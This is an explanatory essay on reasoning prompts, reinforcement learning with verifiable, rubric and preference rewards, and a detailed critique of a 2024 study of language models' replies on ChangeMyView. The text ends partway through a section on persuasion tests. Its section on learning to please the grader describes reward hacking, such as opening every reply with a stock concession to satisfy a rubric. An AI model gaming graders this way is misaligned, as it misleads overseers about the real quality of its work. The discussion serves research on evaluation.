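By 2025, adding "think step by step" to a prompt was becoming less useful. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each per prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised the average score by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. The changes were small for the reasoning models: o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini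 gained 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Requests with the phrase took 20% to 80% longer.

Even the larger gains partly reflect a poor baseline, a direct prompt that told models to answer "without any explanation or thinking". Many models write out some working by default, so the study partly measured the harm from stopping them. Step-by-step prompts also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%, because the extra reasoning sometimes introduced mistakes on questions it would otherwise have got right.

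*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes the change to training data full of worked solutions. A model specialised in mathematics will produce a complete solution in its own style when given only the problem statement, and instructions about how to reason may interfere. Too much reasoning is now a more common complaint than too little. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes reasoning models that write thirty steps for a three-step problem, many of which check or restate earlier ones.

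In early 2024, a zero-shot prompt usually got an answer with little or no working shown. A reasoning model now answers the same prompt with a long chain of thought, so any comparison of its results with older zero-shot results also compares different amounts of reasoning.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In outline, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works like this:

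1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as the question about the tray of eggs, whose answer is 15.
2. It makes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the chain of thought.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

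The process then repeats with thousands of other problems. For code, the program runs tests instead of comparing answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for its final answer and $y^*$ for the known correct answer. The term in brackets is 1 when $y$ matches $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, so training maximises the expected share of correct answers.

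Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for the fourth step. It scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. Suppose a model tries the egg question 16 times and gets it right four times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

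Open-ended questions are a problem at step 3 because they have no $y^*$. If a developer nominated one, such as the reply that won a delta in a ChangeMyView discussion, none of the model's attempts would match it word for word, so all of them would score 0 and their advantages would also be zero. Replacing the exact match with an overlap metric such as ROUGE-L would give different attempts different scores, but the model would then learn to write replies that resemble the nominated one.

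Although the program doesn't check the chain of thought, this training still changes how models reason. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 256 training questions and sorted them into groups of five. Correct responses with larger advantages looked more like the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length, and wrong responses in that style tended to get smaller penalties. A single training step with these advantages moved the model measurably towards thinking mode. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer gets its largest advantage when most of its group is wrong, so a likely explanation is that long reasoning is more common in correct answers to hard questions.

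### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry that improvement over to other areas. Training on mathematics therefore may not make up for the lack of an answer key for open questions.

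Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
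|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. Imitation cut its accuracy on the simpler tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning improved it. The paper reports 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores in that category average 51.0%.

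Huan and colleagues think the difference comes from how much each method changes the model. Imitation trains the model to produce text it would not have written itself, and its word choices shifted a lot, even on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, and mainly changed how often it used logical connectives such as "but" and "so".

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics needn't damage a model's other abilities, but weaker evidence that it improves them. About 60% of the gain on the simpler tasks comes from one dataset of conversational questions, CoQA, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. A starting score of 10% on a reading-comprehension test suggests that the model before this training was often answering in the wrong form, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to finish with a clear answer. The gain was only 0.8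 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about how to write something. IFEval is the closest of these tasks to an open-ended request, though a program can still check whether the model complied.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested models on open-ended requests, such as writing an email or an essay outline. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests that a model grades using rubrics, reasoning models trained on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. But several of those reasoning models had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and Huan and colleagues' results suggest that imitation alone could explain much of the deficit. Neither study made the most useful comparison, which would be to have people judge the open-ended writing of the model trained only by reinforcement learning on mathematics against the original model's.

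In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection to claims of transfer. They regard reasoning in language models as a family of behaviours that depend on the task and on how a model is trained and tested. An improvement on one benchmark can come from the prompt, the checking program or the structure of the benchmark, without any improvement in general reasoning.

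### New abilities or more reliable ones

There is also a dispute about whether this training gives a model new abilities at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with the base models they came from, using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of its k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

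$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The trained models did better when k was small, as expected, but the base models did better when k was large. The study also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

A made-up example with two problems shows how a model can get better by one measure and worse by the other. The base model solves the easier problem in 30% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier problem in 95% of attempts and never solves the harder one. With one attempt at each, its average score rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the easier one.

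One objection is that pass@k with a large k is too generous to the base model. Many mathematics problems have a short numerical answer, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach it by luck or through faulty reasoning. Another objection is that the result depends on the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its base if the problems come in a suitable order. This is plausible because of how GRPO works. A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, but practice on easier problems might raise its success rate on the hard one slightly above zero, and the model could then learn from it. The 2025 paper itself found that imitating a stronger model can add new lines of reasoning, but imitation was also the method that badly hurt performance on simpler tasks in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

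This dispute matters less for open-ended questions. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model make 256 attempts and keep one that works, but no program can pick the best of 256 draft replies to a post on ChangeMyView, where the poster reads one reply from each challenger. If a model already writes a persuasive reply one time in fifty, training that raised the rate to one in two would be very valuable even if it added no new ability. But the training would need some way to identify the persuasive replies.

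### Rubrics as rewards

One option is to replace the answer key with a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. A model judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

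Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are errors the answer should avoid. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the known answer, the formula gives the ordinary verifiable reward.

Suppose someone asks, "I twisted my ankle yesterday and it's swollen. Should I see a doctor?" Here is a short rubric with these weights, applied to three replies.

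| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to have it examined if it can't bear weight (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Advises rest and raising the ankle (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions numbness as a warning sign (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Gives a typical recovery time (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids claiming that swelling proves a fracture (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
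| Reward | | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

The weights add up to 3.6. Replies A (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) and B (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) each meet criteria worth 2.6, so each gets a reward of 2.6 / 3.6, or about 0.72. Reply C, which might be a single vague sentence, still gets 0.25 for avoiding the pitfall. The mean of the three rewards is about 0.56, so training would make replies like A and B more likely and replies like C less likely. It would favour A and B equally, even though B leaves out the one essential piece of advice.

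Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. In their best method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weighted scores. They used this and several other rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with 16 attempts at each prompt. They then tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The results below are for 1,000 conversations held out of training.

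| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade, with no other guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's grade, with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's grade, with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by 12. Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" worked less well than criteria written for the particular question. Since HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, some of the gain could come from training on the same kind of scoring. But on multiple-choice questions, which were scored without rubrics, a similar model trained on science questions scored up to 7% higher than a model trained on the judge's unguided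 grades.

Medicine is a fairly easy case because doctors largely agree on what an answer about the ankle has to include. People have no such agreement on what to include in a reply to the claim that "be yourself" is useless advice before a date.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports one study in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with a fixed answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical solution, which a check of the final answer would miss. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) have subject-matter experts help write the rubrics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) relies on the gap between producing a good answer and recognising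 one, which would help to explain how a judge that couldn't write an excellent answer can still train a model to write better ones.

### Rewarding the answers that people prefer

Bhaskar and colleagues had a chat model write a chain of thought before answering, then used a preference model to score only the answer. Preference models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new one. Developers have long used them to train chat models, but those models normally answer without a chain of thought. The training goal is the same as for verifiable rewards, except that a preference score, $r(y, x)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, replaces the check against a known answer.

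They trained small models on about 7,500 real user requests. For each model that reasoned before answering, they trained another in the same way but without the reasoning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the chain of thought. In each cell below, the first score is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
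| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 73.1 → 71.5 |

Reasoning raised chat scores by 3 to 8 points for all four models. It also raised creative writing scores for three of them, but lowered general knowledge scores for three. In some of its chains of thought, the trained Llama model listed the constraints in a request and revised its plan before answering, which looks useful for open-ended work.

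Reasoning helped more here than when Sprague and colleagues asked models to plan, probably because these models had been rewarded for plans that led to better answers. Even so, most of the improvement came from the preference training. Training without reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's chat score from 10.1 to 35.8, and reasoning added another 8.2 points.

### Learning to please the grader

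A reward based on a known answer, as in arithmetic, is hard to exploit. A reward from a model judge or preference model is easier to exploit, because training strengthens anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the answer. Gunjal and colleagues warn that preference models tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. Rubrics are more specific, and in their tests a rubric helped judges of every size distinguish answers approved by medical practitioners from altered versions. But they used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to give rewards during training and to grade the results, so the score would also have risen if the trained model had learned to exploit that judge's quirks.

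One result in Bhaskar and colleagues' study raises the same suspicion. Their best model has only eight billion parameters, yet it scored 50.4 on WildBench, against 46.2 for GPT-4o. On ArenaHardV2, another chat benchmark, it scored 22.9, against 32.1 for GPT-4o. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that their model did relatively badly there, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that benchmark contains a lot of mathematics and code. The small model may also have become very good at writing the kind of answer that graders rate highly. This matters less when comparing models with and without reasoning, since both learned from the same preference model. But reasoning could also make it easier to work out what a grader will rate highly.

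For example, replies on ChangeMyView that concede a point are more likely to win a delta, so a developer might reasonably add "concedes a point to the poster" to a rubric. The easiest way for a model to meet that criterion is to begin every reply with "You're right that this is complicated", whatever the post was about. A judge that checks each reply separately would keep giving credit for this, while regular readers of the forum would soon learn to skip the sentence. To catch the problem, researchers would have to test the trained model on people, or at least on a judge that wasn't used in training.

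## The 2024 ChangeMyView study

Amirizaniani and colleagues had graduate students rate the reasoning in their three models' ChangeMyView replies, and used automatic metrics to measure how closely the replies resembled popular ones from the forum's users. GPT-4 did best on both measures, but the students found its reasoning adequate in only 36% of cases. The researchers concluded that even the most advanced models fall short of human reasoning about other minds, but their data don't support this, mainly because nobody rated the human replies.

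### Posts, models and prompts

The researchers downloaded the forum's 1,000 most recent posts, the oldest from February 2024. For each post, they took the five replies with the highest vote scores (upvotes minus downvotes), all of which had to be positive. After removing posts with too few replies, they had 845 left. Each model then wrote five replies to each remaining post, for a total of 4,225 replies from people and 4,225 from each model.

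The study tested Zephyr-7B, Llama2-Chat-13B and GPT-4, all released in 2023. Amirizaniani and colleagues describe the three as known for exceptional reasoning, but only GPT-4 was close to the best available. Models have improved so much since then that even GPT-4's results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The researchers say the posts were too new to have been in the models' training data. The models could still have memorised earlier discussions of the same opinions, because people had been posting on ChangeMyView for eleven years, and a complaint about tipping in 2024 would mostly attract the same objections as earlier ones. Amirizaniani and four co-authors returned to the subject in a 2025 conference paper, *How Does Memorization Impact LLMs' Social Reasoning?*, which uses both seen and unseen queries.

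The researchers first asked the model only to generate five "reasoning answers" to the question. The replies were generic and often irrelevant, which the researchers blamed on the prompt's vague wording. Brown and colleagues had this problem in mind when they called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard". In the replacement prompt, the ChangeMyView researchers gave the model the post's title and text and told it to imagine being a Reddit user who comes across the post on ChangeMyView. They asked for five reasoned replies that would sway the poster and ended the prompt with an instruction to approach the task step by step.

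The baseline in this study is already a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The researchers didn't test that prompt without its last instruction, or any prompt with examples. A few-shot version with two or three replies that had won deltas would have been easy to run. Without it, it's unclear whether the models did badly because they had no examples.

Asking for five replies at once probably also affected their quality. GPT-4's replies averaged about 50 words, or two to three sentences. Human replies were typically about as long, though some ran to 400 words. Tan and colleagues found that longer replies were somewhat more likely to win a delta, and a model asked for a single reply would almost certainly write more than 50 words. The study is therefore better at measuring how well GPT-4 lists five short arguments than how well it makes a single good argument.

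### How the assessors rated the replies

Ten graduate students in computer science rated the models' replies to 100 randomly chosen posts. That came to 1,500 replies, and two different students rated each one independently. The criterion was "reasoning correctness", which the researchers defined with five questions:

- Does the reasoning adequately address the question?
- Is it relevant?
- Does it accurately represent the information provided and the conclusions drawn from it?
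- Is it logically sound?
- Does it lead to a clear, well-supported conclusion?

The assessors began with a five-point scale and agreed poorly, with raw agreement of 45% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Raw agreement rose to 62% on a three-point scale (kappa 0.48) and to 84% on a yes-or-no scale (kappa 0.66). Amirizaniani and colleagues considered a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 acceptable, so they kept the yes-or-no scale.

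The poor initial results may be partly due to the statistic. Standard kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and might have given the five-point scale a higher score.

On the yes-or-no scale, the assessors judged the reasoning adequate in 23.52% of replies from Zephyr-7B, 28.19% from Llama2-Chat-13B and 35.69% from GPT-4. These rates may look low because the standard was strict. The researchers don't say whether a reply had to pass all five questions. If it did, a reply with an 80% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass all five only 33% of the time, so GPT-4's rate would be compatible with fairly good replies.

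The denominator of these percentages is also unclear. Each model had 500 rated replies, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, but none is. For Zephyr-7B, 23.52% of 500 would be 117.6 replies. Counting each assessor's verdict separately, for a total of 1,000 per model, doesn't produce whole numbers either. The researchers describe the rates as the consensus among assessors, so they may have excluded replies on which the two assessors disagreed.

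That choice would matter. If the assessors disagreed about GPT-4's replies as often as they did overall (16% of the time), they would have agreed on about 418 of the 500 replies and approved about 149 of those. Both assessors would then have approved 30% of all the replies, and at least one would have approved 46%.

A bigger problem is that none of the five questions concerns the person who wrote the post. Imagine a post arguing that adults don't owe their parents visits, whose author mentions in passing that their father hasn't phoned in six years. One reply gives the usual case for visiting, that parents make sacrifices and people regret staying away. Another suggests that the poster may be right about this father but wrong about parents in general. Only the second reply takes account of what the poster revealed, yet an assessor could reasonably answer yes to every question for both. The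 ratings are therefore a poor measure of theory of mind, though they may be a decent measure of argument quality.

### Adding the poster's state of mind

In a second round, Amirizaniani and colleagues added text to the prompt that labelled the user's intent, the user's emotion and the sentiment of the post, and told the models to consider these and think step by step. They call this "prompt tuning", which usually refers to training in which a developer adjusts a set of numbers fed in ahead of the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, but they did no training. The new prompt was still zero-shot by the usual definition.

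The researchers used small language models to produce the labels. They labelled emotion with a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a dataset built from Reddit text. It ranks 28 emotions, such as admiration, anger and curiosity, by how likely each is to fit a piece of text, and the researchers kept the top one. They got the sentiment by sorting the 28 emotions into positive, negative and neutral. They also used named entity recognition, which normally picks out names of people, places and organisations, to find emotional expressions in the posts. They don't explain how they adapted it.

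GoEmotions suits the forum reasonably well because both come from Reddit, but the intent classifier is a poor fit. It was a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on CLINC OOS, a dataset with 150 categories of intent for task-oriented dialogue, such as requests to book a flight or check a bank balance. None of those categories is likely to fit a person who wants to hear objections to an opinion. The classifier might take "visits" in the post about parents as a sign of a travel enquiry, when it should return "out of scope".

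The researchers expected this and had a fallback. When a post was out of scope, they used the words that had contributed most to that classification as the intention. For the post about parents, they might then prompt the model to consider the user's intent "visits father". Those words were already in the post, and they don't describe an intention.

Even a perfect intent classifier might not help much, because nearly everyone who posts on ChangeMyView intends to defend an opinion and hear what might be wrong with it. A challenger would learn more from knowing which of the poster's reasons matters most to them, which is a question about beliefs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses a taxonomy from research on young children that divides theory of mind into seven areas: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts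 (what someone can see or hear), beliefs and non-literal communication. Of these, the added labels cover emotions and, in name, intentions.

The ratings improved all the same. Kappa in this round was 0.72.

| Model | First prompt | With the three labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 23.52% | 29.43% | 5.91 points |
| Llama2-Chat-13B | 28.19% | 35.09% | 6.90 points |
| GPT-4 | 35.69% | 43.21% | 7.52 points |

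These gains are the study's best evidence that the models had been overlooking the poster. If GPT-4 had already taken the poster's emotion into account, a label for that emotion shouldn't have improved its replies. The labels came from much smaller models, so GPT-4 could probably have inferred the emotion without them.

But other explanations are possible. The students rated the two sets of replies in separate rounds, so they may have become more lenient in between. Both rounds used the same 100 posts, though no student saw the same post twice. In the second round, the researchers had the students focus on how the information about mental states influenced the reasoning, which suggests the students knew what the new prompt was supposed to improve. It would have been safer to mix the two sets and not tell the students which was which.

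Chance may account for some of the gain too. The researchers give no significance test for the ratings. If GPT-4's 500 replies in each round were independent, its improvement of 7.5 points would just exceed the margin of error of about 6 points. But GPT-4 wrote the five replies to each post together, so they will tend to have similar strengths and faults. If all five always got the same rating, the margin would be more than 13 points. Using the same posts in both rounds narrows the margin somewhat, and chance is a less likely explanation because all three models improved.

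Two more prompts would have shown whether the labels mattered. One could tell the model to consider the poster's emotion and intention without saying what they were. If this worked as well, the benefit would come from the reminder. The other could give each post the labels from a different post. If wrong labels helped as much as right ones, the benefit couldn't have come from the information they gave about the poster.

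Amirizaniani and colleagues also ran the emotion classifier on the replies. They report that people expressed a broader range of emotions, while the models' replies were mostly admiring, approving, neutral or curious. Zephyr-7B had a statistically significant result only for joy, which they take as a sign that it is less emotionally developed than the other two models. The number of significant results is a strange measure of emotional development. A reply can be full of emotion and still miss how the poster feels. The models were instructed to give compelling reasoning, which could explain much of their restraint.

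### Matching model replies to human ones

For the automatic evaluation, the researchers treated the five popular human replies to each post as the standard. They scored every model reply against every human reply, which gives a grid of 25 scores per post, and kept only the best match for each model reply. The model's score for the post is the average of those best matches:

$$S = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \max_{i} \, s(h_i, m_j)$$

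Here $h_i$ is a human reply, $m_j$ is a model reply, and $s$ is their similarity under a metric such as ROUGE-L.

A made-up grid with three replies on each side shows how this works for the post about visiting parents.

| | Model: parents made sacrifices | Model: you owe them for raising you | Model: would you visit if your father apologised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: parents gave up a lot for you | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
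| Person: you'll regret it when they die | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Person: visits let grandchildren know the family | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Best match | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The model's score is (0.62 + 0.58 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.51. The question about the father lowers the average because none of the popular replies asked it, even though it is the only reply that responds to the poster's own situation. If the model had instead repeated the point about sacrifices a third time and scored 0.60 for it, its average would have been 0.60. Ignoring the arguments about regret and grandchildren does not lower the model's score.

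The matching rule requires a model reply to resemble only one of the human replies, so a model can do well on a post where people made five different arguments. But its argument has to be one that someone made and other readers upvoted. The upvotes didn't necessarily come from the poster, so deltas would have been a better guide to which replies changed the poster's mind, but the researchers didn't use them.

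These are GPT-4's scores with each version of the prompt.

| Metric | First prompt | Sentiment added | Emotion added | Intention added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.279 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.357 |
| BLEURT | 0.411 | 0.428 | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.480 |
| BERTScore | 0.593 | 0.599 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.661 |
| MoverScore | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.350 | 0.368 | 0.402 |

Amirizaniani and colleagues seem to use the name BERTScore for a different measure from the standard one, which matches the individual words of two texts by meaning. They say they used cosine similarity with all-mpnet-base-v2, a model that turns a whole passage into a single list of numbers. Two passages on the same subject usually get similar lists, even when they take opposite sides. A score of 0.593 may mean little more than that GPT-4 and the forum's users were writing about the same topic.

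The researchers report the improvements from the first prompt to the last as percentages, such as 7.88% for GPT-4 on ROUGE-L, but these are differences between scores, multiplied by 100. GPT-4's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.279 to 0.357, a relative increase of 28%, so reading 7.88% as a relative increase would greatly understate the change. For BERTScore, the relative increase is 11%.

There is some doubt about GPT-4's final scores, though, because the text and the results table differ. The text gives combined scores of 0.327 for ROUGE-L and 0.472 for BLEURT, while the table gives 0.357 and 0.480. The table of improvements matches the higher figures, so the text is probably wrong. But 0.357 is a surprisingly big jump, because it makes GPT-4's ROUGE-L gain from all three labels nearly double the sum of its gains from each label separately. For the other two models, the combined gain is smaller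 than the sum. With 0.327, GPT-4's relative increase would be 17%.

### Why similarity may have risen

Adding the emotion raised GPT-4's BERTScore by 0.034, while adding the sentiment raised it by 0.006. The researchers suggest that sentiment made little difference because most posts came out as neutral, which gave the models little to use. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gain from emotion, because they derived the sentiment from the emotion. A neutral post must have had an emotion from the neutral group, quite possibly "neutral" itself, which should have been about as unhelpful.

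Perhaps the neutral group included more informative emotions, such as curiosity. Or the extra text may have contained words from the posts. The researchers openly used the posts' words for intentions that were out of scope, and their search for emotional expressions may have had the same effect. A model told to consider "visits father" will probably use those words more often in its replies, and people who answer the post will use them too. The replies would then score as more similar even if the model understood the poster no better. This explanation fits the result for intention, which has the weakest connection to what posters want but produced GPT-4's largest single-label gain on three of the four metrics.

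The assessors' ratings are another reason not to treat similarity as a measure of reasoning. With all three labels, Zephyr-7B's replies scored higher than GPT-4's original replies on every metric, including ROUGE-L (0.312 against 0.279) and BERTScore (0.641 against 0.593). But the assessors found adequate reasoning in 29% of those Zephyr-7B replies and in 36% of GPT-4's original ones.

Before the labels were added, the metrics differed little between the models. BERTScore ranged from 0.582 for Zephyr-7B to 0.593 for GPT-4, with no statistically significant differences, although the assessors approved GPT-4's replies one and a half times as often. ROUGE-L, BLEURT and MoverScore did show significant leads for GPT-4 over both other models. Amirizaniani and colleagues say that this order agrees with the assessors', which is true when the models are ranked under a single prompt but not when both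 the model and the prompt change.

### The missing human scores

The study cannot show that models reason less well than people, because the assessors rated 1,500 replies from models in each round and none from the forum. GPT-4's 36% approval rate would be a clear shortfall if they had approved 60% of the popular human replies, but it would be the better result if they had approved only 30%. Either is plausible, since a typical human reply was also about 50 words long and few people on Reddit write with a checklist for fallacies in mind.

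Amirizaniani and colleagues say that the models' replies lacked the depth and nuance of human reasoning, and that their evaluators consistently reported this. But the evaluators gave only yes-or-no answers, and none of the five questions mentions depth or nuance. The researchers cite other papers alongside the claim, and those may be its real source.

The similarity scores have the same gap. The human level for ROUGE-L is the score that one person's reply would get when matched against other people's. That level is below 1, a perfect match, because people write different replies, so a score of 0.279 isn't necessarily very poor.

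The existing data were enough to calculate this. In the example about visiting parents, suppose the reply about sacrifices has a similarity of 0.34 to the one about regret and 0.38 to the one about grandchildren, and the last two have a similarity of 0.30. Matching each human reply to the most similar other human reply gives 0.38, 0.34 and 0.38, for an average of 0.37. The model scored 0.51, so by this measure its replies would be more "human-like" than the human ones.

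A human reply has only four other human replies to match, while a model reply has five, which tends to make the model's best score slightly higher. A fair comparison would leave out one human reply at a time and score both that reply and the model's replies against the remaining four. This would still measure resemblance, not quality, but it would at least show whether models resemble people less than people resemble each other.

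The choice of human replies also favours the humans. The researchers took the five most popular replies to each post, which on a busy post might be selected from several dozen, but used whatever five replies each model wrote when asked once. Even if the assessors had rated both and preferred the human replies, this would show only that the models' first attempts were worse than the forum's favourites, not that they were worse than an ordinary person's replies.

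### The researchers' own explanation

Amirizaniani and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Because many different replies can be valid, they compared each model reply with five human replies. They accept that the subjectivity of reasoning still affected the results, and they say it is probably the main reason for the remaining gap between models and people. They add that shortcomings in the models may also have contributed.

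Using five human replies helps, since more references cover more of the good arguments. But five popular replies may cover only two or three distinct arguments, especially if early commenters make the obvious ones and collect most of the votes. The explanation also weakens the study's main conclusion, that divergence from the human replies reveals a critical limitation in the models' theory of mind. If the models score low because their valid arguments differ from the popular ones, the low scores aren't a sign of deficient reasoning.

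The paper's other stated limitations are that all the data are in English and that Reddit users are treated as representative of people in general. The paper also leaves to future work the unanswered question of whether models take mental states into account without being told to, which is close to the question the study set out to answer. A prompt that includes the poster's emotion can't show whether a model would have noticed the emotion on its own.

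A direct test would vary the poster's state of mind while keeping the opinion the same. In one version of the post about parents, the father hasn't phoned in six years. In another, he phones every Sunday, and the poster finds the long drive exhausting. A challenger who pays attention to the poster would reply differently to each version, while a model that lists the standard arguments for visiting would write much the same reply twice. Assessors could then judge whether the change in the replies suited the change in the post, without needing an answer key or a set of popular replies.

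The researchers also criticise Kosinski and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, another well-known 2023 paper, for making broad claims about theory of mind based on one aspect of it and a few examples. The criticism is reasonable, and their own study uses many more questions. But it also bases a broad claim on a narrow measure, which is whether short arguments seem sound to computer science students.

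### Publication and later use

Amirizaniani and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 9 June 2024 and haven't replaced that version, so it still has the conflicting scores for GPT-4. The same five authors published it later that year at CIKM, a computer science conference, under the title *Can LLMs Reason Like Humans?* Amirizaniani puts the acceptance rate at 21%.

Later papers on theory of mind cite either the preprint or the conference paper, which are easy to mistake for two separate studies because the title changed. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) and *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cite the preprint, while *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) and *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cite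 the conference paper.

Sarıtaş and colleagues classify the study as text completion in their table of theory-of-mind benchmarks, but they define text completion as filling in a missing part of a sentence. Their category for longer, open-ended responses, which researchers usually score against reference texts, would fit better. They also contrast theory of mind with the same three structured tasks, but they cite different papers for the models' successes.

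The most useful follow-up would judge people and models by the same standard. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) did this by comparing ChangeMyView arguments written by people and by three models on the same features, including logical soundness.

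## Persuading readers on ChangeMyView

OpenAI and a team at the University of Zurich also compared models with people on ChangeMyView, and the models did much better in both comparisons. Both comparisons measured persuasion rather than reasoning. OpenAI asked human graders how persuasive each reply was, while the Zurich team posted replies on the live forum, without telling its users, and counted deltas. The results are good evidence that models from 2024 could write persuasive replies, but they do little to show that the models understood the people they were persuading.

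### OpenAI's test

OpenAI designed its test to check whether new models were becoming dangerously persuasive. It took existing posts from the forum, had models write replies, and collected human replies for comparison. Graders saw a post with a reply from either a person or a model and used a rubric to score the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 scores in total.

In September 2024, OpenAI published results in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. The results are percentages, each giving the chance that a random reply from the model scored higher than a random human reply.

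| Model | Chance of outscoring a human reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% |
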